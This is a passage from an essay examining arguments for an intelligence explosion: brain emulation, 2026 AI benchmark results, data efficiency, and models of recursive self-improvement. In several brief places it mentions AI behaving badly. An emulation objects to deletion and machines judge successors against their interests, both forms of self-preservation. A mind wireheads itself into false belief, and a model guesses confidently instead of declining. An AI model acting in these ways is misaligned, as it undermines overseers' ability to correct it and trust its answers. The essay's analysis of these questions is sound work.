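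Science may have a similar problem. In the comments under the guide, PhilGoetz wrote that he had counted significant advances on four lists. By his count, advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor, so science gained almost nothing from the extra people. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists have time to read only a small share of what others publish.

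Other commenters thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, where the first experiments needed little more than a piece of the material and a few wires. Some years later, a publishable result required a perfectly clean stack of graphene and boron nitride layers, with wires in exact positions. Lists of great advances may also mislead, because their compilers tend to choose the few most important from each period, however much work those advances took. The count is therefore poor evidence that extra scientists achieve nothing, but it is a reason not to expect a thousand copies to make a thousand times as many discoveries.

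How well artificial researchers would do depends on which of these explanations is right. If human scientists are held back because they can't keep up with one another's work, copies of an artificial researcher that shared their memories might do much better. But if the easy discoveries are gone, the copies would find the remaining ones hard too.

### Pooling memories and communicating directly

Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program that combine their databases regularly, so that each knows everything the others learned in the past hour. In a neural network, learning changes the strengths of the connections. Byrnes suggests merging these changes so that every copy benefits from the others' experience. Developers already do something similar when they train large networks on many processors, but they combine the changes often, before the copies can diverge. Merging copies that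 had spent a year apart would be harder, because one might have learned Portuguese using the same connections that another used to learn chemistry.

Swapping memories also requires a common format. Bostrom thinks the first emulations could not do this, because different brains don't share one. Even two copies of the same person would start with identical wiring but grow different synapses as they learned.

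Transferring everything a brain has learned would also take time. If its synapses store 10¹⁵ bits, as Cannell estimates, sending that data over a link that carries a trillion bits a second would take about 17 minutes. For a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human one, that is nearly 12 days of thinking time. Sending only the changes would be quicker.

Sotala suggests that minds might instead share single skills as self-contained modules, so only one mind would have to learn each skill. This would be easiest if engineers had designed the skills to be separate. Speaking French involves hearing, memory, grammar and control of the tongue, and nobody knows how to move that skill from one person's brain to another's.

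Engineered minds might also communicate without words. Sotala says many human misunderstandings arise because people connect the same words with different concepts. Recent copies of one mind would have nearly the same concepts, so they might send each other patterns of activity directly. Minds that had learned separately would need a translation. Hawkins, talking about brain implants on the Lex Fridman Podcast, said a machine can learn to interpret hundreds of signals from a brain, but billions would be a totally different problem. If the receiving mind could follow only one line of thought at a time, as people do, it would receive messages much faster than it could think about them.

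### Fatigue, motivation and bias

Engineers could work around fatigue without understanding it. Sotala describes a proposal by Carl Shulman to save an emulation while it is rested and motivated, delete it when it tires, and start again from the saved version. The emulation might object to being deleted. The restored copy would also remember nothing of its predecessor's work and would have to rely on notes, which might be acceptable for checking documents but would be a serious handicap in research that takes years to master.

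Engineers could edit out the neural effects of tiredness and boredom without erasing the brain's memories, but they would have to know how the brain produces these effects. They might be able to build a brain-like AGI that doesn't get tired or bored. Byrnes thinks such an AGI could also be more interested in ideas and in getting things done than most people, and less interested in status and gossip. Hawkins likewise believes that motivation is separate from intelligence. He compares the cortex to a map, which shows how to reach a place but doesn't determine where to go, so designers would have to supply the goals.

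Removing an artificial researcher's boredom could make it continue with a hopeless project long after a human would have given up. Sotala also warns of wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. An emulation distressed by its friends' deaths, for instance, might make itself believe they were still alive, and then have no wish to correct the delusion. Sotala suggests testing such changes on copies first, or proving mathematically that they leave the mind's goals intact. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for anything as complicated as a brain.

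Better motivation might also improve teamwork. In large human groups, each member can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing much. Copies that shared a goal and had no self-interest would not have this problem. John Danaher, who reviewed Sotala's survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, doubted it would be so simple. Some self-interest might be useful to any intelligent machine, and even ants do not cooperate perfectly.

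Some human biases come from mental shortcuts. People asked how much a company will grow in the next five years tend to answer an easier question, such as how fast it has grown so far. More intelligent people are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, so Sotala thinks that limited computing power causes at least some such errors. If so, a larger or faster mind might make fewer of them without anyone editing it to remove the biases. Other biases, such as excessive confidence that helps people attract allies, may have evolved because they were socially useful, and more computing power might not remove those.

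Shortcuts also save time, and a mind that reasoned everything out from the beginning would be slow. Scientists already use peer review and statistics to catch one another's mistakes, so an unbiased machine would have a smaller advantage over a good research group than over one person working alone.

### Could a machine have ideas that people cannot?

Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals. He also points out that seeing takes an enormous amount of computation but feels effortless because the brain has specialised machinery for it. People have no such machinery for engineering or programming, so they have to think about them slowly.

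Sotala describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code the way the visual cortex perceives objects. People can see that a blue object is blue in both red and yellow light. A codic cortex might recognise just as easily that two very different programs do the same calculation. As an example of what better methods can achieve, Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000. That problem was narrow, though, and nobody knows whether thinking in general has as much room for improvement.

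The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that machines could have ideas that people could never understand. He believes that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch* (2022), that the brain can run any program, given enough time and memory, so a machine's hardware could be better only in speed and memory, and that people could use the same technology to increase their own.

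Deutsch also considered whether some concepts require a special part that human brains lack. He said such a part could only be another kind of computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. Engineers could build an artificial one and connect it.

Even if Deutsch is right about all this, an engineered brain could still be far better than a natural one. It could be faster and have more memory, and people would have to add technology to their own brains to keep up. His argument is about what people could understand with unlimited help, whereas the second premise is about the brains they have now.

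One objection to the argument itself is that being able to carry out every step of a calculation does not mean understanding it. In *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, an online discussion of Deutsch's claim, one participant recalls knowing enough arithmetic in kindergarten to learn every basic logical operation. In principle, the child could have performed any computation, but without knowing what it was for or how it related to anything else.

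Another participant in the same discussion argues that a limit on how much a brain can hold can become a limit on what it can understand. A brain, unlike a truly universal computer, has limited memory. Suppose a problem involves 20 ideas, which form 190 pairs. Someone who can think about five ideas at once sees only 10 pairs at a time, so comparing every pair takes at least 19 attempts. If the solution depends on how six of the ideas fit together, that person can never see it all at once. Writing the ideas down helps, but the person still has to read them a few at a time.

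Lack of speed can have a similar effect. If a person needed a billion seconds to work through what a machine thinks in one, they would need 32 years to follow a single second of its reasoning. People could in principle understand the machine's ideas, but nobody would live long enough to understand many of them.

Patel objected that people differ too much in ability for all of them to be universal explainers. In one survey, more than a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy and could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, except in people with brain damage, such differences come from software, by which he means knowledge, culture and what people want to learn. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to do the work of learning it.

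Patel then cited identical twins who grew up in different families. Their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as between one person's scores when they take the test twice. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond, without realising it, to some unknown trait that the twins share. This is possible, but different families would have to treat the twins alike in whatever way affects IQ, and Deutsch could not say what the trait was. A genetic influence on how well their brains learn is a simpler explanation.

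This disagreement may not matter much for engineered brains. If people differ in their software, some software is far better than the rest for learning quantum computing, and engineers could give every copy of the brain the best software they could find or write.

### Parts that are tuned to one another

Several of these improvements involve changing only one part of a brain. But evolution and a lifetime of learning have adjusted the parts to one another. If engineers made the neurons in one area easier to excite, the areas they connect to would receive more signals than usual, which might cause a seizure.

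Sotala recognises that many of the advantages, such as removing biases, designing new mental abilities and transferring skills, depend on how easy minds are to understand and modify. If intelligence is a collection of separate tricks with no simple core, improving it could be slow and difficult. Sotala also cites Richard Loosemore's argument that it may be impossible to work out mathematically how a mind will behave from how its parts interact.

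Trial and error would help. Bostrom notes that engineers could add neurons to one area of an emulation, or change how excitable neurons are, far more easily than in a living brain. But some harm might not appear for a long time, or might affect abilities that nobody thought to test.

It may also be safer to change a brain before it learns. When researchers redirected young ferrets' optic nerve fibres into the hearing pathway, the auditory cortex adapted to the new input. An emulation of an adult has already learned to use its existing parts, so a large change might disrupt much of that learning. A brain-like AGI could learn with the new parts from the beginning, but its builders would have to retrain it to test each design.

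Copying a whole brain, or running all of it faster, does not upset the balance between its parts, so engineers could do both even if every attempt to redesign the brain made it worse.

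## What current AI systems show about exceeding human cognition

A digital mind can be fast and easy to copy without resembling a brain. The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are LLMs, which hardly resemble brains. Their record over the past two years is evidence about whether progress slows at the human level and whether a machine has to imitate the brain to exceed that level.

### Overtaking people on tests

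In March 2026 the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% and the best models from Google and Anthropic at 99% and 98%.

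OpenAI's 100% came on a setup adapted to its own models. GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger version of the model, scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup. People don't forget their reasoning between moves, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison. But Astra's score is about 30 points lower without it, which shows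 that the model depends heavily on the software around it.

ARC Prize also measured how much experience each player needed, counted in actions. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's September model used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions even after AI could solve the games. However, the comparison is with the median person rather than the best players, and ARC Prize does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

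Progress in mathematics has been almost as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then solved 13% of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that AI had by then solved every problem in the tier at least once, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

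OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had kept back, which suggests that OpenAI's access did not give the model an unfair advantage.

Scores on these tests did not level off near the human level, as they should have if that level were a barrier. But a test capped at 100% cannot measure how far a model has surpassed people, and someone had to know the answers to the FrontierMath problems to mark them.

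### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems do not have that limitation. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a day later independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it. In September an internal OpenAI model had settled another of the most famous open problems, about the equations for fluid flow (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Scientific American).

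There is still no version of the Riemann hypothesis proof that a person could read, so for now people know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. David Deutsch could still be right that people can understand anything that can be explained, since a mathematician could follow any one step, and someone may find a shorter proof.

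Alpöge is an expert, so the proof is evidence of what a mathematician and an AI can do together. It is harder to tell what AI can do alone, or how often it fails. The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and how much people helped.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Five AIs worked on them without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the other four solved none. This low success rate isn't below the human level, because every mathematician who had tried these problems had also failed, and $300 buys only a few hours of a mathematician's time.

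### Where the same systems are weak

Models that can do research mathematics still fail at some simple household tasks when they control a robot. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a test in which LLMs controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, doing a sum on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and no model got any items into the washing machine.

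Anthropic found in August 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Eon Systems' virtual fly also relies on separate trained controllers to move its legs.

Robots in the real world are slower still. On the hardest tasks in one benchmark, the best LLM succeeds one time in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, which evaluates robot software. But robots are improving rapidly. In August 2025, the best system succeeded at least four times in five on 17% of the tasks in five benchmarks. That share rose to 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. If the pace of those last three months continued for another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks. At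 the average pace of the past two years, it would finish only about a quarter. The higher forecast is based on only three months of data.

LLMs also guess when they cannot answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, meaning that it guessed at 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly instead of declining to answer. Only one model answered more questions correctly on the same test. Mowshowitz writes that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wants.

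People's abilities are uneven too, but in a different way. Movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while mathematical ability has had almost no time to evolve, so most people can easily load a dishwasher but struggle to prove a theorem. The same tasks need not be difficult for a machine that acquired its abilities differently.

Guessing is a more serious weakness than clumsiness for the argument about an intelligence explosion, because research rarely involves household chores. A program like Lean can immediately reject a wrong guess in mathematics, but showing that a confident claim in biology is false may take months of laboratory work. Superhuman performance in mathematics therefore does not guarantee the same in other sciences.

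### Aeroplanes and birds

Writers on AI often use the history of flight to argue that a machine could outdo the brain without working as the brain does. Many early inventors tried to build machines that flapped their wings. The engineers who succeeded used fixed wings and a separate engine, and aeroplanes now fly faster and carry more than any bird.

LLMs' results in mathematics are good evidence that brain science, though it may still turn out to be useful, no longer looks necessary for building machines that exceed people, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers. LLMs borrow little from neuroscience. They don't have spiking neurons or cortical columns, and they don't develop through a childhood as people do. Doubt that anyone will ever emulate a brain is therefore not a good reason to conclude that machines will never surpass one.

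However, the comparison with flight also suggests that engineers may still have something to learn from the brain. The Wright brothers worked out how to steer partly by watching birds twist their wings. They could ignore the feathers because people already knew something about lift and drag. Nobody has an equivalent theory of thought, so engineers don't know which of the brain's features they can ignore. Birds can also still do things that airliners can't, such as landing on a branch. The strongest candidate for a similar advantage in the brain is its ability to learn from so little data.

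### How much less data people need

A startup called Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to look for AI that learns more as people do. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. David Cahn, whose firm invested in the company, argues in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that data now limits AI more than computing power does, because there is only one internet and developers have already used it. The company and its investors have an interest in the data-efficiency gap being large.

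The usual way to calculate such a ratio is to divide the amount of data a model trained on by the amount a person has received. For example, Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. A child has heard something like 100 million words by age 13, so the model trained on about 110,000 times as many. A three-year-old who already speaks well may have heard only 10 million, which would make the ratio about 1.1 million. These two ratios cover almost the same range as the company's estimate.

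But people do not learn only from words. Zheng and Meister's figures for the brain, about 10 bits a second for behaviour and a billion for the senses, give very different answers when applied to the 117,000 hours that a person has been awake by age 20:

| What to count | One person | Llama 3 | Who received more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million by age 13 | 11 trillion | The model, by 110,000 times |
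| Bits, at the speed of human behaviour | 4 billion by age 20 | 60 trillion | The model, by about 14,000 times |
| Raw bits, including everything the senses take in | 4 × 10¹⁷ by age 20 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | The person, by almost 900 times |

(The second row counts one bit for each character of the model's text, because English is so predictable, and the third counts eight.)

The last row probably understates how efficiently people learn. Most raw sensory data is repetitive, and people who have been blind from birth learn to speak and reason well without visual data. Still, the ratio doesn't measure how good the brain's learning algorithm is, because it can change direction depending on which data is counted. Cannell suggests that GPT-4 trained on the equivalent of 1,000 human lifetimes, which is already at least 100 times lower than the company's figure.

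The model and the child also end up with different abilities. Llama 3 can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in several languages, which no 13-year-old can do, and some of its extra training data went into those abilities. Since 2023, researchers have used the BabyLM Challenge to test how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears, limiting training text to 100 million words. On some language tests, the best entries in the first year beat models trained on trillions of words. So better methods can close a large part of the gap in grammar. None of those small models could do research mathematics, though most people who have heard 100 million words can't do it either.

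### Evolution's share

A ratio based on one lifetime leaves out whatever evolution built into the newborn's brain. About 300,000 generations have lived since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. Even at 10,000 individuals per generation, that makes 3 billion lifetimes of trial and error, compared with the 110,000 childhoods' worth of words in Llama 3's training. On this view, the model's training should be compared with evolution and childhood together, and the brain no longer looks efficient.

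That way of counting also has a problem, because each life adds very little information to the genome. Evolution keeps only the genes of those who reproduce, and the whole human genome holds less than 800 megabytes. Evolution also can't have given anyone knowledge of calculus or programming, which are far too recent. It could have supplied a good starting structure and good rules for learning. If it did, the brain's advantage is real, but to reproduce it engineers would only need to find out what those 3 billion lifetimes produced, which they could study in any living brain. This is the strongest remaining reason for AI developers to study brains.

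A trained model has a starting structure too, which may be why GPT-6 Astra could learn new games in fewer actions than people. Its inefficiency is mostly in the original training, which developers have to do only once. If a model needs as many words as 110,000 children do and then runs as a million copies, the training comes to about a tenth of one child's words per copy.

Nobody knows how much a machine would gain from combining the abilities of current models with the brain's way of learning. The gain might be small in mathematics, where a model can practise on as many problems as needed and have a computer check the answers. It could be much larger in fields where data is slow or expensive to collect. For example, a system learning how patients respond to a new drug could not get a trillion examples.

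## Would a better artificial brain design still better ones?

Human engineers could build machines that exceed people and then keep improving them at a human pace. The fourth premise is that the machines would be better than people at designing their successors, and that each generation would be better at it than the last. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee either. The best chess players do not write the best chess programs, and even a designer who keeps improving can make slower progress if the design problem gets harder faster than the designer improves.

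### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence depends on the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also states the requirement exactly, without the word "intelligence". Let G(x) be system x's score on some capacity, such as programming, and G′(x) the highest score of any system that x could build. An explosion in G requires that people can build a system that scores higher than they do, and that whenever one system's G is 10% higher than another's, its G′ is at least 10% higher too.

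If people score 1 and can build a machine that scores 1.1, that machine can build one that scores 1.21, and so on. If only the first condition held, people could still build the machine that scores 1.1, but that machine might only be able to build another that scores 1.1.

The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, over enough generations. Whether it holds depends on the measure of intelligence. Chalmers accepts that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps its logarithm, on which it fails. The measure therefore has to be meaningful apart from the argument, such as the number of useful discoveries a system makes in a year.

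Chalmers groups the possible obstacles under three headings:

- **Structural obstacles.** Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, people might be unable to build anything better than themselves, or each improvement might be smaller than the last.
- **Correlation obstacles.** Machines might get better and better at programming, say, without getting better at science or anything else people care about.
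- **Manifestation obstacles.** Machines might be able to build better successors but never do it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the gains would continue forever but never total more than about 21%. He replies that small differences in ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is fair evidence that ability matters a lot at the human level, but it compares people at a single stage of progress, so it can't show whether the next stage would need someone twice as able as Turing or a thousand times as able.

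A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed that the same reasoning can predict something nobody expects, a "teaching explosion". If people trained a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and so on. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the pupils' brains would eventually cause diminishing returns. An AI designer can change the brain itself, which removes that particular limit, but the argument for an intelligence explosion still depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper focused on that thesis.

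He thinks that if an explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is motivation. Machines might decide that creating successors was against their interests, or people might design them not to want successors. An emulated scientist would have the same reasons as a human one for not wanting to train a replacement.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom put the question as a fraction in *Superintelligence*:

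rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first, all the effort comes from people. The crossover, as Bostrom calls it, is the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises too.

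If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the growth in optimisation power, and intelligence increases by the same amount each year.

A brain emulation might be easy to improve at first and then very hard. Engineers could speed up the first working emulation by buying more hardware and removing details from the simulation that turned out not to matter. After that, they would have to redesign a brain they did not understand. But faster emulations would speed up both the design work and the testing. At 1,000 times human speed, a test of a modified emulation that takes three months at human speed would take about two hours.

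Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more mental work better minds produce in return for the mental work put into building them. He looked for evidence in human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew several times larger over a few million years, and natural selection does not seem to have needed much greater pressure for each further improvement, which suggests that returns were not falling steeply. Yudkowsky also argued that the history of science is a poor guide because its results have gone into better tools rather than better brains.

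The evidence from evolution is suggestive but limited, because natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved. Human evolution can therefore show how hard the next improvement was, but not how much a smarter designer would help. Yudkowsky himself presented the paper as a set of open questions, and proposed that each side draw a curve of the returns it expected and check it against history.

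### A model with two exponents

Economists use a simple model for how research builds on itself:

dA/dt = k R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the current design, R is the amount of research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. In Bostrom's terms, k R^λ is optimisation power and A^(β−1) is recalcitrance.

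We can model self-improvement by setting R equal to A. This is plausible because, if A is the efficiency of the software, doubling it lets developers run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, even if they are no smarter. The equation becomes dA/dt = k A^(1+λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

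With β = 1, r is the same as λ, and small differences in it have large effects:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, compared with the first | Length of the tenth doubling, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 | 6.5 |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. If the first takes a year, all ten take under six years when r is 1.2 and 30 years when r is 0.7. When r is 1.2, even an infinite number of doublings would take less than eight years, so the model must break down before then, as Solomonoff's speed explosion must.

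Whether progress speeds up depends on r, but r doesn't determine by how much. An r of 1.2 could also come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which may be more realistic, since copies of a researcher probably duplicate some work. Each doubling would then take 0.93 times as long as the last, and ten doublings would take a total of 7.5 times as long as the first.

The model also treats improvement as continuous, whereas developers usually have to train a new system before they can use a new design. Suppose the first doubling takes nine months of research and three months of training. With r at 1.2, the research time shrinks with each doubling but the training time does not. Ten doublings then take about 6.8 years instead of 5.8. Because no doubling can take less than three months, progress would eventually level off at about four doublings, or a factor of 16, each year, which is still extremely fast.

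Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Developers can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. For brain-like AGI, each generation would take at least as long as a new mind needed to grow up. Byrnes's figure of a couple of weeks would allow up to 26 generations a year. Engineers who edited an emulation would not have to retrain it from the start if it could adapt to the change.

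### Estimates of r

If research effort grows steadily, the model predicts that A will eventually grow r times as fast as research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the number of doublings in efficiency by the number of doublings in research effort.

Epoch AI's researchers did this for several kinds of software in 2024, and estimated r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with 1.2 in the middle. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1, as it must for progress to accelerate, is about 58%.

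As software gets closer to the best that its hardware can run, improvements must become harder to find, and r must fall below 1. An explosion might therefore start and then fade. Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into a single year, and only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

It is also hard to estimate r from past data because AI companies have been adding computers as well as researchers. Suppose a company's software efficiency doubled 1.5 times a year while its staff doubled once a year. If only staff count as research effort, r is 1.5. But suppose the company's computing power for experiments doubled twice a year over the same period, and staff and computers contributed equally. Research effort then doubled 1.5 times a year, the average of the two, so r was only 1.

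If AI replaces the staff and the company gets no more chips, only half of the research input can grow, so the effective r falls to 0.5 and progress slows down. But if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, the same chips can run more experiments, and r goes back up to 1. So the same record supports an r of 1.5, 1 or 0.5, depending on how much research relies on experiments and whether better software reduces the compute they need.

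### Can thought replace computing power?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for the output of research that uses labour L and computing power K is

output = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The halves mean that both inputs start out equally important. If σ is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually stops any increase in labour from helping. The formula gives the following results when the number of equally good researchers grows but the supply of chips stays fixed:

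| Elasticity (σ) | Research output with 1,000 times the labour | Most that extra labour could ever achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times as much | No limit |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Near 0 | No change | No change |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their basic model gave 2.58, which means researchers can replace computing power quite easily. When they instead measured computing power by how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10, effectively zero, which means extra researchers would achieve nothing without more chips. The two estimates are at opposite ends of the table.

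Which one applies depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they predict it well, a thousand artificial researchers could test their ideas on small models. Otherwise, most would have to wait for a turn on the largest machines. Better researchers might also need fewer experiments, because they would choose more promising ones. The data could not show this, since the companies have never had researchers much better than the best humans.

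Faster coding raises a similar problem. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. In a discussion of the estimate, one participant considered a team that spends half its time coding. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work and the team wastes no code, even instant coding can at most double the team's output of code. Another participant reported that AI lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

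An intelligence explosion driven by better hardware would avoid the shortage of chips but be limited by slower processes. Participants on an email list discussed seven possible bottlenecks, from investment to the speed of light, and Loosemore and Goertzel responded to them in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They thought investment would not be scarce once someone had demonstrated a machine that could do AI research. They were less certain about experiments, because some take a fixed amount of time however many people work on them. But they thought a clever enough experimenter might learn the same thing from many tiny, quick tests instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow.

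Loosemore and Goertzel also argue that an explosion can begin only once an AI is good enough to work in an AI laboratory and to understand its own design. Until then, the speed of human thought limits progress. On its first day, an emulation of a leading neuroscientist would be good enough to work in the laboratory but would not understand its own design.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

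In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this growth will cause a break in human history. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects intelligence to grow this way needs very strong evidence, because very few things grow at an accelerating rate for long.

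One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining the usual growth in the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad expects artificial researchers to face the same problem.

But rising difficulty doesn't necessarily rule out an explosion. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Over roughly the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which makes r about 5. If chips could have designed their successors at that rate of return, progress would have accelerated enormously. For the US economy as a whole, however, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of only about a third. Thorstad is right that rising difficulty can prevent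 an explosion, but whether it would depends on how closely AI research resembles chip design rather than the average industry. Estimates for software fall between the two.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of a program's speed adds a roughly constant number of points to its rating. If intelligence works the same way, a thousandfold increase in efficiency might make a machine only somewhat smarter.

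This argument depends on the scale used to measure skill, a problem Chalmers also found in his own argument. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in that ratio. Nobody knows which scale corresponds to skill at research. The growth model doesn't need such a scale because it counts researchers instead of rating points, and it requires only that extra copies do useful work. Thorstad's better objection to that version is that bottlenecks could make the copies useless, and estimates of σ vary too widely to rule this out.

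### Chollet's brain in a jar

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was impossible. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Yudkowsky, quotes much of the essay and answers it point by point.

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus, and a human's for being human.

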